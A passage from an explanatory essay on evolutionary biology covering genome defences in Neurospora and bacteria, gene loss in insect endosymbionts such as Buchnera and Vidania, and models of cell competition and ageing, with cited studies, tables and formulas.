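The defence also appears to harm genes that have no duplicate. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate* (2020), sequenced parents and offspring from several crosses and counted the new mutations. They repeated the count in strains with a defective copy of *rid*, a gene the defence needs, and in strains lacking both *rid* and *dim-2*, which the fungus needs to methylate its DNA. The figures are averages per genome per sexual generation:

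| Strain | All new mutations | Mutations in coding sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal defence | 136.6 | 5.34 |
| *rid* defective | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| *rid* and *dim-2* missing | 1.92 | 0.17 |

The normal mutation rate per DNA letter is about a hundred times higher than any previously reported outside viruses. The number of mutations in coding sequence, the part of the genome that specifies proteins, is about ten times the previous record, which humans, chimpanzees and rice shared despite their much larger genomes.

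The defence mostly avoids coding sequence. Five mutations per generation land in coding sequence, compared with about 50 if they fell at random. Of the mutations inside duplicated DNA, fewer than 1 in 500 were in coding sequence.

Only 21 of the 296 coding mutations that Wang and colleagues classified were of the standard kind, a C changed to a T in or near a duplicate. The others mostly lay in DNA with no duplicate and included many other types of change. They were still much rarer when the defence was missing, so Wang and colleagues describe them as associated with the defence but not its direct product.

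It is uncertain how much rarer coding mutations are without the defence. Compared with normal strains, they were about 30 times less common in the double mutant but only about three times less common when *rid* alone was defective. The double-mutant figure is based on only 13 mutated sites, and the strains may differ in ways unrelated to the defence. Wang and colleagues consider the double mutant the better guide because the single mutant probably keeps some of the defence's activity.

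Most mutations that affect genes are harmful, so the burden would be substantial even at the smaller estimate. In evolutionary theory, selection usually lowers mutation rates, but in *Neurospora*, protection from transposons may have been worth the extra mutations.

### CRISPR and a plasmid worth having

Bacteria depend more on gene transfer than on duplication within a sexual cycle, and they have their own defences against foreign DNA. About half of them have CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of DNA from past invaders, called spacers, in the bacterium's chromosome. The bacterium copies the spacers into RNA, which guides proteins to destroy matching DNA, whether or not it is harmful.

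*Dealing with the Evolutionary Downside of CRISPR Immunity* (Jiang, Maniv and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when bacteria need the DNA that their defence blocks. The researchers used a strain of the skin bacterium *Staphylococcus epidermidis* with a spacer against a plasmid that carries resistance to mupirocin, an antibiotic that hospitals apply inside patients' noses before surgery. They mixed the strain with bacteria that could pass on the plasmid, then spread the mixture on plates containing mupirocin, which killed any *S. epidermidis* cell without the plasmid.

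CRISPR reduced the rate of transfer by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. The researchers examined 111 of the cells that acquired the plasmid anyway. Phages usually escape CRISPR through mutations in the stretch that the spacer matches, so one might expect the plasmids to have done the same, but none had. Instead, all 111 bacteria had a defective defence:

- 55 had lost the entire CRISPR region.
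- 24 had a transposon inserted into a gene that the defence needs.
- 18 had a small mutation that disabled it.
- 14 had lost the spacer against the plasmid, in some cases along with others.

The largest deletion removed 11.6% of the genome, yet the deletions had little or no effect on growth in the laboratory. Jiang's team estimated that more than 1 cell in 10,000 had already lost its defence before the plasmid arrived. At that rate, a population of 100 million would contain over 10,000 cells able to take up the plasmid.

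Well-defended cells blocked the plasmid and died, but the population survived because some of its members were poorly defended. Jiang and colleagues propose that bacteria in nature repeatedly lose CRISPR when they need foreign genes and regain it by gene transfer when phages become common. Their experiment made losing the defence look less harmful than it usually is, though, because there were no phages to kill the defenceless cells.

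Cholera bacteria provide a natural example of a blocked gene. Epidemic strains get their toxin gene from a phage that inserts itself into the bacterial chromosome. According to *Microbial defenses against mobile genetic elements and viruses*, strains that have picked up certain defence-carrying mobile elements acquire the gene less easily.

Even blocking a harmful plasmid may bring little benefit. Van Sluijs, van Houte and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction systems antagonize bacterial adaptive immunity*, studied a plasmid that slowed *E. coli* growth by 27% without antibiotic. Bacteria with CRISPR immunity to the plasmid should have done much better than non-immune bacteria, but after two days of competition they had no significant advantage. The plasmid carries genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that destroys the plasmid can run out of antidote while the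 toxin is still active. When the researchers added an antidote gene to the chromosome of the immune bacteria, their fitness in the presence of the plasmid rose to about 15 times that of their competitors.

### Restriction enzymes that cut their own cell

Most bacteria also have restriction–modification systems, which are simpler than CRISPR and have no memory of past infections. Typically, two enzymes recognise the same short DNA sequence. One marks that sequence in the cell's own DNA with a methyl group, and the other, the restriction enzyme, cuts the sequence wherever the mark is missing. Phage DNA is usually unmarked, so the restriction enzyme can cut it. If the marking enzyme runs short, some of the cell's own DNA will also be unmarked, and the restriction enzyme can cut that too.

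In *Biology of restriction-modification systems at the single-cell and population level*, Pleška (2017) measured how often these systems cut their own cell's DNA in *E. coli*, using a fluorescent protein that cells produce when their DNA is damaged. About 0.91% of cells with the EcoRI system showed damage, compared with 0.57% of cells without it, a difference of roughly 1 cell in 300 at any moment. This may be an underestimate, since a cell can sometimes rejoin the cut ends before its damage response begins.

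Another system, EcoRV, caused no measurable increase. It was also less effective against phages, which suggests that better protection comes with more self-attack. Two systems are a small sample, but we would expect this result if a more sensitive defence is also less specific.

Most of the damaged cells repaired their DNA and went on dividing. EcoRI had no detectable effect on growth in a rich medium, but in a poorer one, bacteria that carried it declined relative to competitors. In cells that lacked an essential repair protein, EcoRI raised the doubling time from about 46 minutes to 49. How much this bacterial version of autoimmunity harms a cell therefore depends heavily on whether the cell has the means to repair its DNA.

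Other defences can also react to the cell's own DNA. *RecBCD Prevents Bacterial Autoimmunity by Clearing Self-DNA Ends Produced During Replication Termination* (Govande, Ramsey and colleagues, 2026) found that loose DNA ends can trigger an antiphage system called OLD, which cuts up molecules that the cell needs to make proteins. Bacteria routinely produce these ends as they finish copying their chromosome, but an enzyme called RecBCD normally removes them before they can trigger OLD.

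Restriction systems can also kill cells that lose them. *Base-excision restriction enzymes* explains that when a cell loses the system's two genes, its descendants stop marking their DNA but still contain some of the old restriction enzyme, which cuts their chromosomes. This keeps the system common even when it gives the bacteria little protection, so the system is itself partly a selfish element.

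### Why studies of gene transfer disagreed

Experiments like Jiang's suggest that well-defended bacteria should acquire fewer genes over time. A 2014 review, *Horizontal Gene Transfer among Bacteria and Its Role in Biological Evolution*, concluded that restriction systems "drastically limit" gene transfer. Comparisons of genomes have given less consistent results. In 2015, Gophna and colleagues found no evidence that CRISPR had reduced gene transfer over evolutionary time. Oliveira (2016) found that restriction systems were more abundant in species that exchange more DNA. Kogay, Wolf and Koonin (2024), in *Defense systems and horizontal gene transfer in bacteria*, examined 73 defence systems in 12 species and found that only six were associated with slower gene gain. Three of those six were types of CRISPR.

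The location of the defence genes helps to explain the disagreement. According to *Selfish, promiscuous and sometimes useful*, recent data suggest that most of these genes sit on mobile elements. So a bacterium often gains other foreign genes along with a defence. A plasmid with a defence gene keeps out rival plasmids and phages, and the cell benefits as a side effect.

A made-up example shows how comparing total gene gains can mislead. Two sister strains each gain 2 genes per century. One then acquires a mobile element with 60 genes, including a defence that halves its later gains to 1 per century. After 10 centuries, the defended strain has gained 70 genes and its sister 20, so the defence appears to have increased gene transfer. The totals are equal at 120 after 60 centuries, and after 100 the defended strain has gained 160 genes and its sister 200. If the strain loses its defence before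 the sixtieth century, the reduction never becomes visible in the totals.

Liu, Botelho and Iranzo (2025), in *Timescale and genetic linkage explain the variable impact of defense systems*, found this pattern in real genomes. They analysed 19,323 genomes from 197 species for the seven most common defence systems, including CRISPR and restriction–modification. They reconstructed when each lineage had gained or lost genes and compared lineages that had a defence with their closest relatives that lacked it.

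More than 95% of defence gains occurred on branches of the family tree where the bacteria also gained mobile elements, compared with 71% expected by chance. Losses coincided in the same way. The lineages that gained genes much faster than their relatives were nearly all very young, with fewer than 1 change per 100,000 letters in their core genes. Lineages that gained genes much more slowly were generally at least a hundred times older by that measure. CRISPR was the defence system most often associated with reduced gene transfer, and its genes were the least likely to sit inside mobile elements (10%, against 20% for the other systems).

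Defences do block gene transfer, but the effect takes a long time to show, and bacteria often lose a defence before then. This reconciles most of the earlier findings, though the evidence is still indirect. In most species, Liu and colleagues found no significant association between defences and the number of mobile elements. They also had to treat all restriction–modification systems as one group, which could hide differences between them.

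Restriction systems can also affect single cells and populations differently. Pleška found that they make it harder for a phage to settle in the chromosome of any one bacterium. In a population, though, they increased the number of bacteria that ended up carrying the phage, because they delayed the start of the infection.

Bacteria therefore seem to lose fewer genes to their defences than *Neurospora* does. A bacterial population nearly always includes some cells with no working copy of a given defence, and lineages gain and lose defences frequently. In *Neurospora*, the defence acts on long duplicates in every sexual cycle.

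### Mobile elements that became useful genes

Some mobile elements that got past the defences later became essential. Vertebrates make a huge variety of antibodies by cutting and rejoining gene segments in different combinations, and Werren notes that this process probably came from a transposon. Fruit flies use transposons to maintain the ends of their chromosomes. About a quarter of human promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin reading a gene, contain pieces of old transposons.

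The placenta is a more complicated case. In mice, *Rtl1*, a gene derived from a transposon, works where the tissues of mother and fetus meet. But Werren also describes a proposal that the methylation mammals use to silence transposons was a precursor of the placenta. If so, both transposons and the defence against them contributed to the placenta.

Werren rejects the argument, made by some biologists, that transposons persist because they help species adapt. Selection cannot preserve a transposon today for a use it may acquire millions of years later. A transposon that becomes a useful gene also generally stops copying itself, so its success does not help keep active transposons in the genome.

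Comparing sexual and asexual species can test whether transposons persist because they are useful or because they are parasites. If they are useful, asexual species should keep them, and may need them even more as a source of new variation. Parasitic transposons should decline in asexual species, where they can't spread to new lineages through mating. The few available data favour the parasite explanation. Asexual rotifers and water fleas have fewer transposons, or fewer active ones, than their sexual relatives.

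A more defensible version of the argument is that groups of species with active transposons survive longer or produce more new species. This is hard to test because nearly every species has transposons. But in one comparative study that Werren cites, plants, birds and reptiles with many transposons had a higher risk of extinction, although mammals did not. Lists of captured genes also leave out the lineages that transposons helped to destroy.

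Still, some elements are less harmful to tolerate than others. Cosby, Chang and Feschotte (2019), in *Host–transposon interactions*, argue that some transposons have evolved ways of spreading that do less damage to their hosts, and that a few even benefit the host. Werren mentions recent insertions in fruit flies that are associated with pesticide resistance, so the benefits don't always take millions of years to appear.

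I think the captured genes are a better argument for silencing mobile elements instead of destroying them than for letting them multiply freely, which they support only weakly. The pieces of transposon that now help control mammalian genes come from elements that stopped moving long ago. Methylation can keep an element inactive while its sequence decays slowly, which leaves time for part of it to become useful, whereas *Neurospora* can fill the same sequence with stop signals in a single generation.

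## Bacteria that lose their genes inside a host

Genome defences keep out new genes. Bacteria that live permanently inside insects have a further problem, because they lose most of the genes they already have. The best-studied case is *Buchnera*, whose inseparable partnership with aphids is called an obligate endosymbiosis.

Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains very little of the essential amino acids, which animals cannot make. *Buchnera* makes them. It lives in specialised aphid cells called bacteriocytes, and some of the mother's bacteria pass directly into each developing embryo. According to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, *Buchnera* genomes are 420,000 to 650,000 DNA letters long and contain 400 to 600 genes. The largest are about one seventh the size of the genome of *E. coli*, a free-living relative with about 4.6 million letters.

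### From maternal inheritance to Muller's ratchet

A small founding sample and inheritance through the mother reduce conflict among the bacteria, as they do among mitochondria and body cells. Selection among aphids removes mutants that copy themselves faster but make fewer amino acids, even when they take over inside one aphid.

The same arrangement makes selection among the bacteria less effective. Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis*, cite a count of about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells entering each egg. But strain frequencies fluctuate between generations as much as they would in a population of only 10 to 20 genomes. This smaller number, the effective population size, measures how strongly chance affects which variants survive.

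Suppose a mutation makes a bacterium reproduce 1% more slowly. A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the probability P that one new copy eventually takes over a population of N genomes:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the mutation's advantage, which is −0.01 because the mutation is harmful. When N is 10, P is about 9.1%, slightly below the 10% for a mutation with no effect. When N is 1,000, P is about 4 in 100 billion. Selection among aphids can still remove a family in which the mutation has taken over, but aphid populations are far smaller than those of free-living bacteria, so chance has more influence at that level too.

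*Buchnera* also cannot repair the damage by exchanging genes. If two bacteria carry harmful mutations in different genes, recombination can produce a descendant with neither. Without recombination, the least damaged genomes disappear for good once their carriers happen to leave no descendants. The next-best genomes are then the best available until chance eliminates those as well, a process called Muller's ratchet.

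*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes how the ratchet can shrink a genome. Slightly harmful mutations accumulate in a gene until it stops working. Bacterial mutations delete DNA more often than they add it, so the broken gene eventually disappears.

The surviving genes deteriorate too. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, report that symbiont proteins work less efficiently and are less stable in heat than those of free-living relatives. *Buchnera* partly compensates by making large amounts of chaperones, which help other proteins keep their shape. It constantly produces one of them, GroEL, at levels that *E. coli* reaches only under extreme heat.

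### Other causes of gene loss

Drift, the effect of chance on which variants survive, is the most widely accepted explanation for shrinking symbiont genomes, but relaxed selection probably explains much of the early loss. A host provides a stable, nutrient-rich environment in which many genes become unnecessary at once. In *Large-scale phylogenomics reveals convergent genome evolution across repeated transitions to endosymbiosis*, Forni, Martelossi and colleagues compared 207 species in the order that includes *E. coli* and *Buchnera*. They inferred eleven separate shifts to life inside a host. Genes were lost more than three times as fast at the time of the shift as on nearby branches of the family tree, and loss then continued more slowly.

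The ratchet works gradually, so it does not easily explain such a burst. The kinds of genes lost also fit relaxed selection. Losses rose most for genes involved in defence and in responding to signals, and less for those involved in building proteins or repairing DNA.

Relaxed selection can continue long after the shift. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* describes a *Buchnera* strain that has lost a pathway for making ornithine, which cells use to make the amino acid arginine. The pathway may have become unnecessary because arginine makes up 25% of the free amino acids in the sap of one plant that the strain's aphid host feeds on. An aphid enzyme might also have taken over part of the pathway's function.

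Mutation rates may explain why some symbionts lose genes faster than others. Kinjo, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced mutation rate, relaxed selection, and the 'domino effect' drive gene loss*, studied 67 genomes of *Blattabacterium*, which lives inside cockroaches and one termite species. Over about 282 million years, one lineage lost four genes and another lost 125. If genetic drift caused the difference, the lineages that lost genes faster should have kept a higher ratio of mutations that alter proteins to mutations that do not. The group had earlier found no such relationship, but gene loss did rise with the mutation rate.

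This finding counts against the idea that drift explains why *Blattabacterium* lineages differ, but drift could still be necessary for gene loss in all of them. Kinjo and colleagues treat drift as equally strong in every lineage, and if so, it cannot explain the differences.

Gene loss may also raise the mutation rate. Nearly all the *Blattabacterium* genomes below 600,000 letters have lost a gene that helps cells copy DNA accurately. Across the group, gene loss accelerated roughly exponentially as mutations accumulated. Kinjo and colleagues describe a domino effect, in which one loss can make others harmless because the remaining genes in a broken pathway are no longer useful. According to OIST's *Faster rates of evolution are linked to tiny genomes, study finds*, the researchers could not tell whether the higher mutation rates were adaptive or due to chance.

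Selection can also favour a small genome, which takes less energy and material to copy. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* lives in enormous populations, where drift is weak, yet its genome shrank. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* found no build-up of protein-altering mutations during this shrinkage. Symbionts do show such a build-up. Selection for small genomes may contribute to their gene loss, but it does not explain why their remaining proteins work badly.

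### Dependence on a decaying partner

Bennett and Moran describe obligate symbiosis as an evolutionary "rabbit hole" that is easy to enter and very hard to leave. As the bacteria lose genes, selection favours hosts that compensate. In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the host genome now contains genes for building the bacteria's outer layers. Once the host supplies a function, the bacteria can lose their own genes for it without immediate harm, which makes them still more dependent on the host.

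The host also becomes more dependent. Aphids without *Buchnera* produce few or no young even when their food contains enough nutrients. Over 150 million years, aphids have accumulated mutations that do no harm while *Buchnera* is present but may be harmful without it. Insects can even come to depend on a harmful microbe in this way if it is always present.

Living with *Buchnera* may also have weakened the aphids' defences. Aphids lack several immune genes that other insects use against bacteria of *Buchnera*'s type, and they are susceptible to some bacterial infections. But the genes may have been lost first, making the partnership possible.

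Gene loss can also restrict where a host can live. If an aphid species spends a long period on a plant rich in one amino acid, its *Buchnera* may lose the genes for making that amino acid. The aphids then cannot return to plants that lack it unless they find another source. Each loss does little harm when it occurs, but the accumulated losses leave the host with fewer options if conditions change.

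### One DNA letter and the heat tolerance of aphids

A single mutation in *Buchnera* can determine whether an aphid reproduces after a hot afternoon. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* (Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) describes this mutation in pea aphids. It deletes one of eleven consecutive adenines in the DNA that switches on *ibpA*, a gene for a protein that protects cells from heat, so the gene barely responds to high temperatures.

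Dunbar and colleagues compared two aphid lines from the same clone whose *Buchnera* differed only by this deletion. They kept aphids at 35 °C for four hours on their second day of life. By adulthood, aphids with the normal sequence had about 30% as many *Buchnera* as unheated aphids, while those with the deletion had less than 0.1%. Most aphids with the deletion had no young after a similar heat treatment.

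But aphids with the deletion reproduced faster in constant cool or moderate conditions. The deletion appeared and took over twice in laboratory lines within about five years. Dunbar and colleagues found it in 13% of the aphids they collected across North America. Samples from Wisconsin and New York included aphids with the deletion, but those from Arizona and Utah did not.

A follow-up study, *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance*, estimated that the deletion took over in cool laboratory cultures much more often than mutation alone would predict, which implies a strong benefit. It seldom became common in nature. The deletion shows how much a host can depend on one letter of its symbiont's DNA, but it is a poor example of the ratchet because selection favours it in cool conditions. It is probably also easier to reverse than the loss of a whole gene, since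 copying errors can lengthen a run of identical letters as well as shorten it.

### Cicada symbionts that split into fragments

In many cicadas, the bacterium *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that live in the same insect. Each has kept a different part of the original genome. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* reports that the lineages together still contain all the genes of their single ancestor. If one lineage has lost gene A and another has lost gene B, the cicada needs both lineages.

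Splitting also makes some genes scarce, because only a small fraction of the *Hodgkinia* cells carry them. Those cells do not compensate by reading the genes more often.

The cicada has to pass every lineage to its eggs. Suppose one essential lineage makes up 1% of the *Hodgkinia* cells, and each egg receives a random sample. An egg has about a 37% chance of missing that lineage if it receives 100 cells, and about a 0.004% chance if it receives 1,000. A small founding sample restrains conflict among identical bacteria, but it can leave an egg without necessary genes once those genes are split among lineages.

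Cicadas seem to have responded by giving each egg a larger sample of *Hodgkinia* cells. Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, found that species with more *Hodgkinia* lineages pass more cells to each egg. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* reports the ratio to *Sulcia*, a second symbiont that has not split. Eggs receive about one *Hodgkinia* cell per *Sulcia* cell in species with a single *Hodgkinia* lineage, 2.4 in species with six and 11.2 in the most complex known case.

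### The smallest known bacterial genomes

The smallest known bacterial genomes belong to symbionts of planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (2026), Michalik, Franco and colleagues sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species. Many of the species carried both *Sulcia* and a bacterium called *Vidania*. The two smallest *Vidania* genomes had 50,141 and 52,460 letters, with 68 and 62 protein-coding genes of identified function. The smallest genome researchers have designed for a bacterium growing on its own in a rich medium is about ten times as long.

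These tiny genomes evolved separately in two branches of the planthopper family tree, from an ancestral genome about three times their size. Both have lost the pathways for six of the seven essential amino acids that the ancestor helped to make, keeping only the one for phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. They also lack genes that bacteria normally need to start copying their DNA, so host proteins probably start the copying instead.

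The decay was very uneven. Some symbiont genomes have lost less than 5% of their ancestral genes. Michalik and colleagues found no case of either bacterium gaining a gene. Four of the five *Vidania* lineages with the largest losses live in insects that have lost *Sulcia*. Large losses also tended to coincide with a change in the host's way of life or the arrival of other microbes. For example, the young of one affected family feed on fungi, and one affected species lives in caves.

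Michalik and colleagues argue that selection among hosts is usually strong enough to stop further decay in these ancient symbionts, so later losses are more likely to reflect a change in what the host needs. This fits relaxed selection better than steady decay through Muller's ratchet. The evidence is incomplete because they could not always tell from their sequencing which other microbe or host gene had taken over a lost function.

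### Expansion, replacement and long survival

Bacterial genomes do not always start shrinking as soon as the bacteria move into a host. Siozios, Nadal-Jimenez and colleagues (2024) compared 38 strains of *Arsenophonus*, an insect-associated bacterium, in *Genome dynamics across the evolutionary transition to endosymbiosis*. Genomes had 3.65 to 5.1 million DNA letters in a group that included strains recently adapted to pass from parent to offspring, compared with 3.27 to 3.63 million in a related group that infects insects from the environment.

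Most of the extra DNA came from phages and plasmids, which accumulated as the bacteria lost CRISPR. Siozios and colleagues suggest that phages attack bacteria less often inside a host, so CRISPR becomes less useful. The new DNA included genes for proteins that bacteria inject into host cells, which may have helped them adapt to living inside a host. Strains with a longer history of strict inheritance had the expected small genomes. The direct comparison between strains with known ways of spreading used only nine genomes, but the researchers cite similar expansions in several other groups.

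These results seem to conflict with the burst of gene loss that Forni and colleagues found at all eleven shifts. The difference may depend on how closely the bacteria are tied to their hosts. In Forni's data, loosely associated symbionts did not lose genes significantly faster than free-living bacteria after the shift, and they duplicated genes more often. A brief expansion could also disappear from a family tree if the bacteria later lost the added genes.

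Hosts can sometimes replace a failing symbiont. In one group of spittlebugs, a bacterium related to *Sodalis* has replaced an older partner called *Zinderia*. Bennett and Moran infer that the two once lived side by side, because the newer bacterium occupies a different type of host cell. In sharpshooters, a replacement with more genes for making nutrients may have allowed the insects to switch to a poorer kind of sap. Michalik and colleagues found that all the planthoppers in their study that had lost both *Sulcia* and *Vidania* had a fungus instead.

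Replacing the symbiont solves the immediate problem, but the new partner usually begins to lose genes too. A few insects no longer rely on symbionts at all. Some leafhoppers, for example, appear to have lost theirs after switching from sap to the contents of leaf cells, which are a richer food.

Many partnerships have lasted a long time despite the decay. *Buchnera* persists in almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species, and *Vidania* has evolved alongside planthoppers for about 263 million years. Bennett and Moran infer that new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out. But surviving lineages make the arrangement look safer than it is, because they leave out the insects that went extinct with their symbionts.

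### How much of the decay comes from isolation?

Inheritance through the mother limits competition among bacterial lineages and also isolates them from bacteria in other hosts. Symbionts that can still exchange genes help separate these effects. Mirchandani and colleagues studied *Ruthia*, which lives in a deep-sea clam and passes mainly from mother to offspring. They estimated that each new clam starts with an effective population of about eight bacterial genomes. *Ruthia* has still kept a much larger genome than insect symbionts of similar age, probably because it occasionally moves between clam families and recombines. Bennett and Moran describe an earthworm symbiont, *Verminephrobacter*, whose genome has not shrunk. It passes through both parents and still takes up foreign DNA.

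| Symbiont | Inheritance | Gene exchange | Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera* in aphids | Mother; effective size 10–20 | None detected | 0.42–0.65 million letters |
| *Ruthia* in clams | Mostly mother; effective size about 8 | Probably occasional | About 1.2 million letters |
| *Verminephrobacter* in earthworms | Both parents | Continues | No reduction |

These comparisons suggest that isolation accounts for more of the decay than the small founding sample does. The clam estimate is uncertain because it comes from 20 variants in a single animal, and its 95% interval is 1 to 17 genomes. *Ruthia* lives by oxidising sulphur, so it may need genes that an insect symbiont can do without. The earthworm case is ambiguous because inheriting bacteria from both parents brings different lineages together, which allows more competition as well as more gene exchange.

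*Buchnera* shows that some competition between bacteria is not enough to prevent genome decay. In laboratory experiments, one strain can rapidly replace another inside aphids, sometimes with no detectable effect on the aphids. This competition favours the bacteria that multiply fastest, which may not be the ones that serve the host best. Even when it removes damaged genomes, it only selects among those present, whereas recombination can assemble an undamaged genome from two damaged ones.

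The right kind of competition may still help, judging by mitochondria. They too usually pass through only one parent, yet their harmful mutations rarely take over whole animal populations. Bennett and Moran attribute this to strong selection in the female germline against mutations that impair mitochondrial function. Most of the genes that control mitochondrial copying have also moved to the cell's nucleus, so mitochondria have fewer ways to multiply to the cell's detriment. It is unknown whether aphids screen their bacteria similarly, but they lose bacteriocytes as they age, and Bennett and Moran speculate that this could remove the less productive *Buchnera*.

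## How much competition between cells a body should allow

Competition can clear damaged cells out of a body, as it clears damaged mitochondria out of the germline, so a body that allows too little of it risks filling up with worn-out cells. But competition also lets cheaters spread, and too much of it risks filling the body with them.

### The double bind

Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that this dilemma makes ageing unavoidable in multicellular organisms. They describe each cell by its vigour, the total output it can produce, and its cooperation, the fraction of that output it devotes to sustaining the body. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* lists five kinds of cooperation: holding back from dividing, transporting resources, dying when the body requires it, specialising, and maintaining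 the material around cells. Each benefits the body but puts the cell at some disadvantage.

Nelson and Masel call a cell that has lost vigour senescent and one that has lost cooperation cancerous. They then apply the Price equation to the cells of a single body. For a body of constant size, their result amounts to:

Δv̄ = (α / f̄) Cov(v, f) + D_v

Δc̄ = (α / f̄) Cov(c, f) + D_c

- v̄ and c̄ are the average vigour and cooperation of the body's cells, and Δ is the change over one step of time.
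- f is a cell's competitive ability, and f̄ is the average for all cells.
- α is the share of cells whose division or survival depends on f. It is zero when cells do not compete.
- D_v and D_c are the average changes caused by new damage. Both are negative, because random changes to a working cell mostly make it worse.

When α is zero, only the damage terms remain, so vigour declines. When α is above zero, Cov(v, f) is positive because vigorous cells compete better, and competition can offset the decline. But Cov(c, f) is negative because cells that cooperate less also compete better, so competition adds to the loss of cooperation. A large enough rise in vigour could compensate for this loss, but cells already have high vigour from past selection, so mutations that raise it further should be much rarer than mutations that break cooperation.

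The argument depends on damage rarely reducing both a cell's vigour and its cooperation. If most uncooperative cells were also weak, competition would remove the cheaters along with the worn-out cells. Nelson and Masel think such double damage is uncommon because many cooperative traits have their own machinery, such as the response to signals that trigger cell death. A cell can lose that response and keep its metabolism intact. Competition also quickly removes weak cooperators and multiplies vigorous cheaters, so low cooperation increasingly goes with high vigour. Cells with both kinds of damage also spread, but more slowly than vigorous cheaters.

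In Nelson and Masel's simulations, competition between cells preserved a population of working cells indefinitely if cells could lose only vigour. If cells could lose only cooperation, cheaters took over when cells competed and stayed rare otherwise. When both kinds of damage occurred, competition kept more cells working early in life but let cheaters take over later. Requiring two mutations instead of one for each kind of failure delayed the decline but did not stop it.

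The locations of tumours are consistent with the part of the argument about cheaters. In adult nematodes, only germline cells divide, and only the germline develops cancer. Fruit fly larvae can develop tumours in several tissues, but adult flies develop them only in the gut and germline, where cells continue to divide. This evidence is limited because a tissue whose cells never divide could not grow a tumour under any theory.

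Lineages escape the double bind through the single-cell bottleneck. Competition among sperm or pollen can remove less vigorous cells, and selection among the resulting bodies removes inherited mutations that damage cooperation.

### Must every body age?

The biologist Günter Wagner, quoted in *Forget about major life extension* (2018), compared the result to Kurt Gödel's theorems in mathematics and said it had a "law-like certainty". Josh Mitteldorf, who also models ageing, rejected the claim in *In the press this week* (2017) and in a letter to the journal with Gregory Fahy.

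In the first of these, Mitteldorf argues that a model can show that something is possible but never that it is impossible, because nature may not follow the model's assumptions. In many trees and some animals, the risk of death falls for years, and Mitteldorf puts the age of the Pando aspen grove at 80,000 years. He also argues that mutations in body cells contribute little to human ageing, which he attributes to inflammation, loss of insulin sensitivity and shrinkage of the thymus, an organ where immune cells mature. Finally, he objects that the proof does not show how long the decline takes.

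A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is over whether living bodies meet those assumptions. Nelson and Masel's paper answers some apparent exceptions. Recent observations suggest that turtles and naked mole rats do age, though both once seemed not to. An animal that keeps growing may become less likely to die for a while, but its cells still deteriorate. Perfect repair would prevent this, but damage also affects the repair machinery. Plants can tolerate more competition between cells than animals can because their rigid tissues stop cancerous cells from moving around.

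*Hydra* is harder to explain. Laboratory populations of one species show no detectable rise in death rates with age, apparently because constant cell division replaces damaged cells. *Senescence is not inevitable* concludes from data on many species that some barely decline with age and others improve. Nelson and Masel can reply that decline may be too slow to detect, since they say their model predicts that ageing happens but not how fast. If so, the theorem still holds, but it is less useful as a guide to real bodies, because the double bind does little harm to a body that can slow its ageing until nobody can measure it.

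*How and why does aging occur?* explains that senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, release substances that promote inflammation, and that these cells cause disease when the body fails to clear them. Inflammation may therefore be partly a result of keeping worn-out cells, which makes the dispute over what causes human ageing less clear-cut than it first appears. Worn-out cells would then be more harmful than in Nelson and Masel's model, where they contribute nothing.

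### Calculating the best level of competition

Whether or not ageing is inevitable, a body can age faster or slower depending on how much its cells compete. Michaels and Mahadevan (2023), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, turned the double bind into a model with an exact solution. In its simplest form, a cell either has vigour or has lost it, and either cooperates or does not. This gives four kinds of cell:

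| Cell | Has vigour | Cooperates | Division rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | Yes | f0(1 − k) |
| Senescent | No | Yes | 0 |
| Cancerous | Yes | No | f0 |
| Senescent and cancerous | No | No | f0k |

The strength of competition is f0. Cooperating slows a healthy cell's division by a proportion k. Cells lose vigour at rate μ_v and cooperation at rate μ_c, and never regain either.

Vigour raises a cell's division rate by f_v = f0(1 − k), and cooperation lowers it by f_c = f0k. Because these effects simply add together, the two traits change independently. If every cell starts out healthy, the share with vigour at time t is:

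p_v = (f_v − μ_v) / (f_v − μ_v e^(−(f_v − μ_v)t))

The share that still cooperates is:

p_c = (f_c + μ_c) / (f_c + μ_c e^((f_c + μ_c)t))

A body needs cells that are both vigorous and cooperative, so Michaels and Mahadevan measure its vitality by multiplying the share of vigorous cells by the share of cooperative cells. Vitality starts at 1.

Suppose k is 0.3, μ_v is 0.001 and μ_c is 0.00001. Cooperation fails a hundred times less often than vigour because only about 1% of human genes affect cancer risk. At time 3,000, the formulas give:

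| Strength of competition (f0) | Share with vigour | Share cooperating | Vitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 0.0039 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |

Without competition, 95% of the cells have lost their vigour, although nearly all still cooperate. The best strength of competition, about 0.0039, preserves ten times as much vitality as no competition does. At a strength of 0.02, nearly all the cells are vigorous but almost none cooperate.

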